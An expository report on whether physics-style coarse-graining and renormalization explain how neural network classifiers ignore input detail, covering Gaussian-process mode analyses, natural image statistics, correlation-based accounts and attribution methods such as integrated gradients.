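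This is why the depth-to-width ratio $r=L/n$ matters so much in Roberts and Yaida's theory. When $r$ is far above 1, fluctuations between networks are so large that no simple description works. As $r$ goes to zero, the distribution of trained networks becomes exactly Gaussian, but the hidden layers then keep the random representations they had before training, so they cannot learn to detect the outlines of cats. Roberts and Yaida therefore keep the first correction in powers of $1/n$, which restores representation learning. They argue that most practical networks have a small enough $r$ for this to be accurate. They call the result a minimal model, and it partly meets Batterman and Rice's demand, because $r$ also estimates how much the omitted terms matter. The book prints no experimental plots, but Roberts and Yaida write that they checked the formulas numerically in private and that readers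 can easily do the same.

What drops out here is the value of each individual initial weight, since only the variance $C/n$ matters, and within a class much of the shape of the activation function. To see what happens to input details, we can follow two images through the same random network. In very wide ReLU layers, the angle $\psi$ between the two lists of numbers changes by

$$\cos\psi' = \frac{\sin\psi + (\pi-\psi)\cos\psi}{\pi}$$

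After ten layers, two inputs that start 90 degrees apart are only about 29 degrees apart, while two that start 1 degree apart are still 0.98 degrees apart. The layers therefore shrink large differences a lot and leave small ones almost intact, which is nearly the reverse of what the coarse-graining explanation requires. The formula also depends only on the angle, so if a change of lighting and a change from cat to truck produce the same angle, a random network of this kind treats them alike. Training may change that, as may filters that combine neighbouring pixels, but then the explanation would have to rest on the training or the filters.

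### Modes too weak to learn

Howard and colleagues start from a trained network and sum out parts of the function it computes. They work in the limit where very wide networks become *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is specified by its *kernel* $K(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at inputs $x$ and $x'$.

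Given the distribution of the images, the kernel splits into *modes*. Each mode is a fixed function $\phi_k(x)$ with a strength $a_k$, the variance of that function's coefficient across random networks. The target, meaning the function that the network should learn, is also a sum of these modes, with coefficients $y_k$. After training on $P$ examples, the average network has the coefficient $\mathcal{L}_k y_k$, where

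$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{a}{a + s/P}$$

Here $s$ is the variance of the noise that the method assumes in the labels, which sets how much mismatch it tolerates between predictions and labels. $\mathcal{L}$ is the fraction of a mode that the average network learns. With $s=0.1$ it takes these values:

| Mode strength $a$ | $P=1{,}000$ | $P=10{,}000$ | $P=100{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
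| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 examples $s/P$ is 0.0001. The average network learns modes well above that strength almost completely and hardly learns modes well below it.

The formula is exact only in a limit in which both $s$ and $P$ are very large, where the modes don't affect each other. Otherwise they interact, because the same finite set of examples has to determine all of them. Howard and colleagues handle this by removing the weakest modes a few at a time. Suppose that a batch of modes has total strength $\delta c$, much smaller than $s$. At any one image these modes add a random amount with variance $\delta c$ to the output, and with too few examples to pin them down, this is as good as noise in the label. In the simplest case, where the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables across the images, summing them out changes only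 one parameter:

$$s' = s + \delta c$$

For example, 50,000 modes of strength 0.000001 have a total strength of 0.05. Summing them out raises the noise from 0.1 to 0.15. With 1,000 examples, this reduces the learnability of a mode of strength 0.0001 from 50 to 40 per cent. Deleting the weak modes would miss this effect, just as deleting the middle spin of an Ising chain misses the coupling that summing over it creates between its neighbours. The process stops when the weakest remaining mode is strong enough to learn.

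When the modes are not independent, the extra noise varies from image to image. Howard and colleagues tested this on a small example with a single number $x$ as input and two modes, $x$ and $x^2-1$. The target was the polynomial $x^5-10x^3+15x$, which neither mode can represent, so standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Summing out the second mode gives the average output a slight negative slope in $x$. Simulations with 100 data points, averaged over many data sets, showed this slope. The simulations used Gaussian process regression rather than a trained network.

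This is a real renormalization calculation in that it specifies what is summed out and derives the effect on what remains. But it has no rescaling step, so it can't sort couplings into relevant and irrelevant, as the theory of magnets does. Howard and colleagues leave notions of relevance and universality classes for future work.

A weak mode can also be important to the labels, because the strength $a$ depends only on the kernel and the distribution of the images. If the difference between cats and trucks lay entirely in a mode of strength 0.000001, the average network would recover 1 per cent of it from 1,000 examples and would be useless as a classifier. To explain good performance, we also need to explain why the labels depend mainly on strong modes. This calculation can't do that, because it takes the target as given.

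### Learning curves as a flow

The test error of large networks often falls as a power of the number of training examples, a regularity called a *neural scaling law*. With certain assumptions about the data, Gaussian processes have such laws too. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the missing rescaling step and ask how robust the laws are. They assume the following:

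- The network is very wide, and its $k$-th mode has strength proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$.
- The target's squared coefficients fall off as $k^{-(1+\beta)}$.
- Training is gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and added random noise, run until the distribution of networks stops changing. A parameter $\kappa$ sets the noise level and corresponds to $s$ above.
- The noise is strong enough for the simple learnability formula to apply.
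- A small extra term, with coupling $U$, contains the fourth power of the network's error. It stands for the effects of finite width or for a change in the loss function.

Each step removes the highest-numbered (weakest) modes and then relabels the rest to fill the original range. Two couplings are relevant. The first, $P/\kappa$, sets how many modes are learnable and grows as $b^{1+\alpha}$. The second, $U$, has no single exponent because the extra term links modes however far apart they are, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues can only give a range, which they call a scaling interval. In the case they mainly treat, $\beta=1+\alpha$, the interval runs from $2\beta-1$ to $2\beta$. With $\alpha=0.2$, a step with $b=2$ strengthens the effects of $U$ by a factor between 2.6 and 5.3. They argue that nearly any other added term would also be relevant, unless it contains explicit negative powers of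 $k$.

One might expect growing couplings to spoil universality. Peraza Coppola and colleagues obtain it anyway, because the length of the flow depends on the amount of data. They sum out only the modes that are too weak to learn, which are those beyond

$$k_P = \Big(\frac{P}{\kappa}\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\kappa=3.98$, about 100 modes are learnable from 1,000 examples and about 4,600 from 100,000. More data leaves fewer modes to sum out, so $U$ grows less, and networks with different values of $U$ approach the same scaling law. In a magnet, microscopic differences disappear because their couplings shrink under coarse-graining, whereas $U$ grows under coarse-graining and the differences between networks fade only because more data means less coarse-graining.

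The corrections from $U$ shrink slowly relative to the main terms as the number of examples $P$ grows. For $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, the error of the average network falls as $P^{-0.25}$, the contribution from variation between networks as $P^{-0.17}$, and the slowest correction from $U$ as $P^{-0.33}$. Reducing this correction tenfold relative to the slower of the two main terms therefore takes a million times as many examples. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that such corrections may be significant for any realistic amount of data.

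To check the theory, they trained linear networks, which have no activation function, on artificial data built to have the assumed power laws. With 1,000 examples, the predicted error in each mode agreed well with the simulation, and better than predictions that ignored $U$ or included it only to first order. They also used the flow to calculate new values of $\kappa$ and $U$ for a network trained on 500 examples, and its errors then matched those of the network trained on 1,000. Their scaling-law plots, however, show only a numerical solution of the flow equations and an approximate formula, with no results from trained networks. They found an approximate power law in the kernel of CIFAR-10 photographs, which supports one of the assumptions.

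The strong-noise assumption is the most serious limitation for the puzzle in this report. Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that their approximation predicts identical training and test errors. Zhang and colleagues' networks had no training error on random labels and a test error of about 90 per cent. A theory that always equates the two errors can't describe those networks, so it can't explain what makes networks trained on true labels different.

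### One network from the ensemble

Someone who uses a classifier has one trained network, and the results about modes concern averages over many. A linear network is simple enough to show what gets lost in between. Suppose that its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k\, u_k(x)$$

where $u_k(x)$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the image. The patterns are uncorrelated across images, each $u_k$ has mean zero, and the initial weights have variance 1. The strength of a mode is then just the variance of $u_k$ across images. Howard and colleagues also give a formula for the variation that remains between trained networks, which here means that each weight has variance $1-\mathcal{L}$. With $s=0.1$ and 1,000 examples:

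| Mode strength | Typical amount of the pattern in an image | Average weight, as a share of the correct one | Typical deviation of one network's weight from the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The average network gives almost no weight to the weakest pattern, because positive and negative weights cancel across the ensemble. But in a single network, the weight for that pattern is a random number of typical size 1, as it was before training, because 1,000 examples contain too little of the pattern to correct it.

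On an ordinary image the leftover weight does little harm, since the weakest pattern changes the output by only about 0.001. But if someone adds 0.1 of this pattern to the image, which is no more than the typical amount of the strongest one, the output changes by about 0.1. That is as much as the strongest pattern typically contributes when its correct weight is about 1. In Woodward's terms, the weak pattern fails the test of conditional irrelevance, because changing it by intervention while holding the strong patterns fixed changes the output. The statistical version of the test would hardly detect this, because images from the original source contain so little of the weak pattern.

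One could remove the leftover weights by averaging the outputs of many networks, or by training with the penalty on large weights but without the random noise, which leads directly to the average weights. Either would explain why this particular network is insensitive to the weak patterns, but the explanation would have to come from how the network was trained, because the weakness of the patterns isn't enough. The example is also an easy case for the coarse-graining explanation, because in a nonlinear network the effect of a pattern can depend on everything else in the image.

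### Average predictions and worst-case guarantees

Many theorists would accept this gap to get a workable theory. Simon and colleagues argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a theory of training that predicts coarse statistics of learning and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They compare infinite width to simplifying limits in physics, such as the limit of infinitely many particles, and scaling laws to simple empirical laws such as Boyle's. They treat renormalization as a physical counterpart to the biases and representations that different networks share. They also want the theory to include an explicit account of where it breaks down.

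This approach suits scaling laws, which describe averages, but not the question of whether some small change to a photograph could alter its label, which concerns the worst case for one network.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to use renormalization to help with that second kind of question. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained network, so they are again concerned with a single network. They propose tools that describe its activations or weights at an adjustable resolution. Borrowing from renormalization, they say a tool should have a cutoff beyond which it ignores detail and a notion of which features matter at each resolution. It should also respect locality, meaning that it groups together things that interact strongly. One existing tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's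 activations as combinations of a few features from a learned list. With a longer list, a feature for "scientist" can split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which Greenspan and colleagues compare to seeing a physical system at finer resolution.

They limit the comparison with physics. They don't claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory, or expect each network to have a single correct coarse-graining. They say quantities like width and learning rate are not scales in the required sense. One of their clearest examples is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Even these differ from the physics, because each denoising step acts on individual images, whereas renormalization tracks how an ensemble's couplings change with scale.

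Greenspan and colleagues want bounds on the influence of the fine detail that a description discards, or at least a diagnostic for when it is safe to discard it. They do not yet have these guarantees. Getting them requires finding a notion of scale that the network itself uses, choosing a cutoff, and showing that what happens below the cutoff has little effect above it. As evidence that networks have such a scale, they mention gaps in the strengths of kernel modes and directions in which a network's activations hardly vary. They take these as signs that many directions are negligible for the network.

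Low variance is weak evidence for that, as the linear network shows. Suppose an image contains 3,000 patterns of strength 0.000001, each with a leftover weight of typical size 1. On ordinary images their contributions mostly cancel, and together they change the output by about 0.05. If every pattern keeps its usual size of 0.001 but its sign is chosen to match that of its weight, the contributions add up to about 2.4, 24 times what the strongest pattern typically contributes. A guarantee about discarded detail has to cover such images, but the variance of the patterns predicts only the change on ordinary ones.

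## Does the structure of natural data explain why most input detail can be ignored?

The calculations in the previous section take the images and their labels as given. But photographs come from a world of solid objects and fairly simple physical laws, which may be why a classifier can ignore most of the 3,072 numbers in its input. Lin and colleagues try to explain this using the physical laws, while Batterman and Woodward use the statistics of the photographs.

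### Simple laws

A greyscale image of a million pixels, with 256 possible values for each, can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each possible image. A network with a few million weights can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules, but Lin and colleagues argue that the useful ones fall within that fraction because of physics.

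For each class $y$ they define an energy function, as a physicist would for a magnet, and expand it in powers of the pixel values:

$$H_y(x) = -\ln p(x \mid y) = a + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_{j \le k} c_{jk}\, x_j x_k + \dots$$

The energy functions of physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. Many are also local, meaning only neighbouring variables appear together in a term, and symmetric, meaning the coefficients are the same everywhere. Lin and colleagues consider a microphone that records the air pressure at successive moments. With 1,000 moments, a general polynomial of degree 2 has 501,500 coefficients besides the constant. Locality reduces these to 2,999, and if the coefficients are also the same at every moment, only three remain.

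Small networks can compute such polynomials. Four hidden units can multiply two numbers as accurately as we like, and one extra layer turns the energies of all the classes into a probability for each class. Depth greatly reduces the number of units needed for long products. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers with 160 units, whereas a network with a single hidden layer needs $2^{32}$, more than four billion.

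Their argument also suggests why a network might discard detail in stages. Suppose a picture is made in steps, each depending only on the one before. Someone chooses a cat or a dog, then its colouring and posture, then draws it, moves and resizes the drawing, and adds a background. Lin and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier can undo these steps one at a time, keeping at each stage a minimal sufficient statistic for the preceding step. It could drop the background first, then the position and size. This is the closest their paper comes to giving a reason for layer-by-layer coarse-graining, but the proof shows only that suitable functions exist. Lin and colleagues set aside the question of how training finds them.

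They also warn that simplicity is easily lost. If we leave some of the spins out of an Ising model, the rest will generally have a complicated energy function. A photograph also leaves out a great deal, because the camera records nothing behind the nearest object in each direction.

Batterman and Woodward find the argument "somewhat compelling" but far from complete. They say a small space of target functions is probably necessary for the networks' success but not sufficient. It leaves unexplained how a network that receives pixels arrives at a function that recognises dogs. They think the explanation has to appeal to measured facts about images, and they begin with photographs from the 1990s.

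### Photographs of a wood

In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek analysed 70 photographs of a New Jersey wood in springtime, each 256 by 256 pixels. Forty-five covered 15 degrees of the visual field and 25 covered 3 degrees. They placed the camera at random points along a path, turned it until no nearby object was in view, and tried to keep sky and ground out of the frame. For every pixel they recorded the contrast, the logarithm of its brightness relative to a reference level for that photograph.

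They measured the power spectrum $S(k)$, which gives the amount of contrast at each spatial frequency $k$ (the number of light–dark cycles per degree). Over about two and a half powers of ten in $k$ they found

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19 \pm 0.01$$

Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5, whether we go from 1 to 2 cycles per degree or from 10 to 20, so no scale stands out. Under the same law, the correlation between two pixels a distance $x$ apart falls as $x^{-0.19}$, so doubling the distance lowers it by only about 12 per cent.

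Ruderman and Bialek also averaged the contrast over blocks of pixels, from 2 by 2 up to 32 by 32, much as Kadanoff did with spins. When they rescaled the resulting distributions to the same width, the curves lay on top of one another. None was Gaussian, because very high and very low contrasts were too common. An average of 1,024 independent pixels would have been almost exactly Gaussian, so even distant pixels must be correlated. They compare this behavior to that of a physical system at its critical point. They stress that the scale invariance is a property of the ensemble of photographs, so a single photograph needn't look the same at every magnification.

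Batterman and Woodward report a drastic test that Ruderman made in 1997. He turned every photograph into pure black and white, making a pixel white if its log-brightness was above zero and black otherwise. The exponent $\eta$ moved only from 0.19 to 0.20. (The test has limits. Reassigning grey levels at random would have destroyed the correlations, because neighbouring pixels would no longer have had similar values.)

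This shows that the exact grey levels hardly matter to $\eta$, but not that most input detail is irrelevant to classification. $\eta$ is nearly the same for very different scenes, so it can do little to help a classifier tell a cat from a truck, and the more universal a statistic is, the less it can help with such distinctions.

### Why a heap of cardboard has the same statistics

Ruderman explained the power law with a simple model, which others call the *dead leaves* model. Imagine dropping pieces of cardboard at random places on a plane, each painted a single random shade of grey, with later pieces covering parts of earlier ones. After a long time, photograph the heap from above. Two pixels are correlated only if they show the same piece, so

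$$C(x) = C_0\, P_{\text{same}}(x)$$

where $C_0$ is the correlation within a piece and $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ is the probability that two pixels a distance $x$ apart show the same one.

To find this probability, look at the topmost piece that covers at least one of the two pixels. If it covers both, they show the same piece. If it covers only one, they show different pieces, because the other pixel shows something lower down. Let $p_2$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that a newly dropped piece covers both pixels or exactly one. Then

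$$P_{\text{same}}(x) = \frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x) + p_2(x)}$$

The rest depends on the sizes. Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, give the calculation for circular pieces. A circle of diameter $s$ covers the first pixel with a probability proportional to $s^2$. If it does, it also covers the second with a probability $g(x/s)$ that depends only on the ratio of distance to diameter. When the number of circles of diameter $s$ falls as $s^{-(3+\eta)}$,

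$$p_2(x) \propto \int s^2\, g(x/s)\, s^{-(3+\eta)}\, ds \;\propto\; x^{-\eta}$$

At distances well above the smallest diameter, $p_1$ hardly changes with $x$. The correlation therefore falls as $x^{-\eta}$, which corresponds to a power spectrum of $k^{-(2-\eta)}$.

With $\eta = 0.19$, the cardboard circles between 2 and 4 centimetres across have 88 per cent of the total area of those between 1 and 2 centimetres, and the circles between 4 and 8 centimetres have 88 per cent of the total area of those between 2 and 4. In a real photograph, the relevant size is an object's apparent size, which depends on its actual size and its distance, so the exponent for a photograph of a wood comes from the sizes and distances of the things in it.

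Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001) disputed this in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, arguing that sharp edges between overlapping objects give roughly the observed spectrum for many different distributions of object size. Zylberberg and colleagues think later simulations settled the matter. Partly transparent objects with power-law sizes still gave a power-law spectrum, and opaque objects with other size distributions sometimes didn't, so occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a spectrum. Batterman and Woodward side with Ruderman and suggest that image recognition research that concentrates on edges may be missing what matters for recognising objects. I don't think this follows, because edges may explain little about the exponent and still be an excellent guide to whether a picture shows a truck.

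The calculation also shows how little of an image's structure a two-point correlation captures. Zylberberg and colleagues find that if the pieces' sizes follow a power law, making the pieces transparent only multiplies the two-point correlation by a constant. Yet opaque pieces produce distinct overlapping discs, while very transparent ones produce something close to Gaussian noise.

Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, show a similar pair of images, a heap of discs and a Gaussian texture. Both are approximately scale-invariant, but only the heap contains visible objects. They point out that Ruderman considered only pairs of pixels. For every statistic to be scale-invariant, the number of objects has to fall as the cube of their size. Even then the invariance is approximate, because the model must have a minimum object size to keep microscopic objects from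 covering the whole picture and a maximum to keep a single object from filling it.

### The layered composite

Since correlations between pairs of pixels leave out so much, Batterman and Woodward propose that networks find correlations among three or more. An *N-point correlation function* gives the average product of the values at $N$ points with fixed separations. Materials scientists use these functions to predict how a mixture of substances behaves in bulk, and Batterman and Woodward think networks do something similar with images.

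Their main illustration is a block made of alternating layers of a heat conductor and an insulator. The quantity to predict is its effective *diffusivity*, which determines how quickly heat spreads through it. Let the conductor have a diffusivity of 100 square millimetres per second and the insulator 1, let each fill half of the volume, and assume that both store the same amount of heat per volume. Heat that flows along the layers can take the conducting ones, and the effective diffusivity is the ordinary average:

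$$\alpha_{\text{along}} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 100 = 50.5$$

Heat that flows across the layers has to pass through every insulating one, and the harmonic average applies:

$$\alpha_{\text{across}} = \left(\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{100}\right)^{-1} \approx 1.98$$

The same block, with the same volume fractions, therefore conducts heat about 25 times better in one direction than in the other. To predict this, we need to know how the layers are arranged, which cannot be seen at the scale of single atoms or at the scale where the block looks uniform.

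For plain layers, a two-point function measured separately in each direction would reveal the arrangement. Ruderman's version would miss the difference because it averages over all directions. Irregular mixtures require correlations among more points, which materials scientists estimate from a *representative volume element*, a sample large enough to stand for the whole material. Very few calculations go beyond three points. In Batterman and Woodward's analogy, the pixels correspond to atoms and the label to the bulk behaviour, and a trained network has found the correlations that characterise a representative element for cats, another for trucks, and so on.

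The example of a metal and plastic composite shows that simple averaging can destroy information we need, but it is less helpful in explaining why the remaining detail can be ignored. For the composite, the heat equation relates the arrangement of the layers to the flow of heat, so we can use it to check that moving one grain makes no difference. We know of no equation that relates an image's correlation functions to the label "cat" in the same way.

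A list of higher-order correlations isn't a coarse description either. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels but about 178 million sets of three pixels. A network that coarse-grains must keep only a few combinations of these correlations, and we can't determine from the analogy which ones.

### Spectra of data sets and weights

Batterman and Woodward assemble several pieces of evidence that the correlations exist and that networks use them. For the data sets they rely on Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who treated each image as a list of numbers, calculated the covariance between every pair of entries, and found the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along one pattern of pixels. After a few large ones, the eigenvalues of very different image collections fell off in the same way:

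$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le \tfrac12$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the hundredth pattern has about a thirtieth of the variance of the tenth. Independent Gaussian numbers have a nearly flat spectrum, so the collections share a good deal of structure.

This evidence concerns only pairs of pixels. Batterman and Woodward at one point describe the structure as higher-order, but they later explain that covariance captures two-point correlations. Levi and Oz reproduced the spectrum with correlated Gaussian data, which have no higher-order correlations.

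For the networks, Batterman and Woodward cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who tracked the eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ during training, where $W$ is the weight matrix of a fully connected layer. If $W$ is large and random, these eigenvalues, suitably normalised, lie in a fixed band, which runs from 0.25 to 2.25 when $W$ has four times as many rows as columns. Before training, the layers' eigenvalues fitted this pattern well. In large, modern networks, training produced a heavy-tailed distribution, with some eigenvalues far above the band. Martin and Mahoney conclude that the weight matrices "learn" the correlations in the data.

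The change shows that trained weights are far from independent. It is weaker evidence about where the new correlations come from, because two heavy-tailed spectra can look alike without one being the source of the other. A better test would be to train the same network on data sets with different spectral exponents and check whether the we

ights' spectra change accordingly.

### Sevens and fours

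Batterman and Woodward, working with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, studied MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They converted the images to black and white and calculated, for each of the ten classes, how often two pixels at a given separation are both white. Then they did the same for three pixels, with the third at a fixed offset of 4 pixels in one direction and 8 in the other. Plots of the three-pixel results begin to separate classes such as sevens and fours. Batterman and Woodward take these plots, and similar ones for other offsets, as evidence that higher-order correlations are enough to distinguish the classes.

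The plots compare averages over whole classes, but a classifier has to label single images. Suppose a three-pixel pattern occurs on average 40 times in a seven and 36 times in a four, with a standard deviation of 10 across the images in each class. The averages over thousands of digits would clearly differ, but if the counts are roughly Gaussian, the best rule based on this pattern would still mislabel about 42 per cent of the digits. Batterman and Woodward report no error rate for a classifier that uses the correlations.

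The comparison doesn't show that higher-order correlations are necessary either. Both sets of plots average over every position in the image, which removes information about where the ink is, but a network receives each pixel at a fixed position. A seven usually has a bar across the top and a four usually doesn't, so even the average brightness at each position differs between the two classes.

### Means first, then covariances

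Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, provide the strongest evidence about what networks learn from their data. They conjecture that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent first use simple statistics of the inputs and add higher-order ones later.

They worked this out for a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes of points. Its weights first line up with the difference $m$ between the class means. Next they move towards

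$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} m$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Finally, a fourth-order statistic that would be zero for Gaussian data pushes them closer to the ideal direction. The boundary between the classes remains a straight line throughout, and only its direction changes.

To test the idea on photographs, Refinetti and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, starting from the same initial weights each time. They measured accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images in every case.

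| Imitation | Source of the images | Training steps for which accuracy matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class, with the mean and covariance of that class | About 50 |
| WGAN | Ten image-generating networks, one per class | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a trained classifier | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian images look like coloured fog, yet for the first 50 training steps, a network trained on them did as well on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. So part of the network's early success on new images depends only on the mean and covariance of each class. Refinetti and colleagues found the same pattern in other convolutional networks and in transformers. Batterman and Woodward cite these results in support of their account, though they call the results somewhat preliminary. One reason for caution is that the two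 better imitations are more realistic than the Gaussian mixture, but they don't add three-point correlations first and four-point correlations next. Another is that two networks with the same accuracy may make mistakes on different images.

The order in which a network learns statistics has little to do with scale. The covariance includes every pair of neighbouring pixels, which is about the finest detail an image has. The mean and covariance of one CIFAR-10 class contain about 4.7 million numbers, nearly three times the number of weights in the small Inception. Batterman and Woodward compare the neuron's successive corrections to field theory calculations that start from a Gaussian field, but these corrections involve increasing powers of the weights and do not move from small distances to large ones.

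Learning the covariance can even make a classifier more sensitive to faint details. Suppose the neuron receives two uncorrelated features. The class means differ by 1 in the first feature, which has a variance of 1 within each class, and by 0.1 in the second, which has a variance of 0.001. In the first stage the neuron weights the first feature ten times as heavily as the second. In the next stage the weights move towards $1/1 = 1$ and $0.1/0.001 = 100$, because the second feature, though faint, is reliable. A change of 0.1 in the second feature then counts as much as a change of 10 in the first.

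The clones also suggest that networks use more and more structure as they train. After about 2,000 steps, even the best imitation no longer gave the same accuracy as real photographs. This fits badly with the idea that training gradually removes detail, though late in training a network could also be learning which details to ignore.

### From structure in the data to irrelevant detail

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment shows that the explanation has to involve the relation between images and labels, not just the structure of the images. Randomizing the labels did not change the photographs' power spectrum or eigenvalues of the kind that Levi and Oz calculate, but the networks then did no better than chance on the test images. Refinetti and colleagues' Gaussian mixture does involve the labels, because they fitted one Gaussian to each class. With random labels, all ten Gaussians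 would have been nearly identical.

Even a strong relation between labels and correlations doesn't make pixel detail irrelevant. Suppose each image has three pixels, each with the value +1 or −1, and belongs to class A if the product of the three values is +1 and to class B if it is −1. Each class contains four of the eight possible images. In both classes every pixel has mean zero and every pair of pixels is uncorrelated, so only the three-point correlation separates them. A network that has learned this correlation classifies every image correctly. But changing any one pixel changes the image's class, and if we leave out one pixel, the other two give no information about the class.

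Batterman and Woodward would say that photographs differ because they are highly redundant. They can imagine a collection of images whose class depends on the exact brightness of arbitrary pixels, but those images would look like noise to us. Ruderman and Bialek quantify the redundancy by calculating that a light receptor viewing natural scenes conveys less than 2 bits per image, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, where it could convey about 5. Much of what one receptor registers is predictable from its neighbours.

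Redundancy explains why we can often leave out detail without losing information about the label, but not which detail the network leaves out. If the outline and the texture each identify the animal in every photograph of a collection, each is statistically irrelevant to the label given the other, and a network could rely on either. We also can't predict from redundancy what the network does if someone changes the texture and keeps the outline, which is how one would test for Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

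Batterman and Woodward also conjecture that learned functions work for images partly because both are smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Stochastic gradient descent tends to select functions with small weights, and such functions don't change much over small distances. They cite a 2025 paper by Teney and colleagues as evidence that networks do less well on data without such smoothness.

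A photograph is smooth if its brightness changes little from one pixel to the next, whereas a classifier is smooth if its output changes little between similar images. In a collection of uniformly grey images, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, every image is perfectly smooth. If the label depends on whether the brightness is above one half, a smooth function can represent it well. If the label depends on whether the third decimal of the brightness is even, it changes with every step of 0.001, and no smooth function can represent it well. The conjecture therefore also needs the premise that similar photographs nearly always have the same label.

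This premise is very plausible for photographs. People decide what counts as a picture of a cat, and slightly changing a few pixels wouldn't change their minds. Batterman and Woodward come close to this point when they say that training a network on our classifications trains it to attend to the structures we recognise. This is a good reason to think that much pixel detail is irrelevant to the correct label. But the reason comes from how people see, and the network has no direct access to that. It is trained on labelled photographs, and many functions that give the same labels for all of those photographs give different labels when the pixels change.

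Batterman and Woodward can reply that they set out to explain generalisation, which concerns typical images. They say that typical or attainable behaviour is what matters in practice, and they criticise classical learning theory for providing worst-case bounds. I think this is a fair defence. A network that relies on texture generalises well as long as new photographs have the usual textures. But on this reading they have explained good test scores without establishing the coarse-graining claim that the network ignores the rest of the detail.

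Some evidence suggests that networks rely on detail of this kind. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites Jo and Bengio's finding that convolutional networks depend too much on surface statistics of images, and that applying a Fourier filter to the training images drastically reduced test performance. Such a filter changes the strengths of different spatial frequencies, which Ruderman and Bialek measured in their photographs. The paper also cites Shah and colleagues, who attribute both reliance on accidental correlations and vulnerability to adversarial examples to the preference for simple functions. That preference, which Batterman and Woodward count on to match networks to images, may therefore also lead networks to use statistics that people disregard.

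## Does highlighting the input features that mattered explain an output?

If both the outline and the texture identify the cat in a photograph, we can't tell from a correct label which of them the network used. An *attribution map* seems to show this directly. It scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output, and for a photograph we can display the scores as a picture. Even if only the cat's outline lights up, we can't conclude that the network ignored everything else without knowing what the scores measure.

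### From gradients to maps

The simplest map uses the gradient. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for its predicted class, given image $x$. The map gives pixel $i$ the value $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when we alter that pixel slightly and leave the others alone.

The weakness of this method is that it considers only slight changes. Take a network with two input features:

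$$F(x_1,x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1) + 0.2\,x_2$$

The first part rises with $x_1$ until $x_1=1$ and then stays at 1, so the unit is *saturated*. At the input (2, 1) the output is 1.2.

| Feature | Gradient | Output if we set the feature to 0 | Integrated gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The gradient map leaves $x_1$ blank, although removing $x_1$ takes away most of the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-feature version of this example to motivate *integrated gradients*, the method in the last column:

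$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggest a black one. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores add up to 1.2, the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, always holds for integrated gradients.

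DeepLIFT, the method presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also deals with saturation by comparing the input with a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues object that its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

But a zero from integrated gradients doesn't mean a feature is irrelevant either. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). All along the path $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, so it gets the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting $x_1$ to 0 does. Another method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features from their baseline values to their actual ones, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

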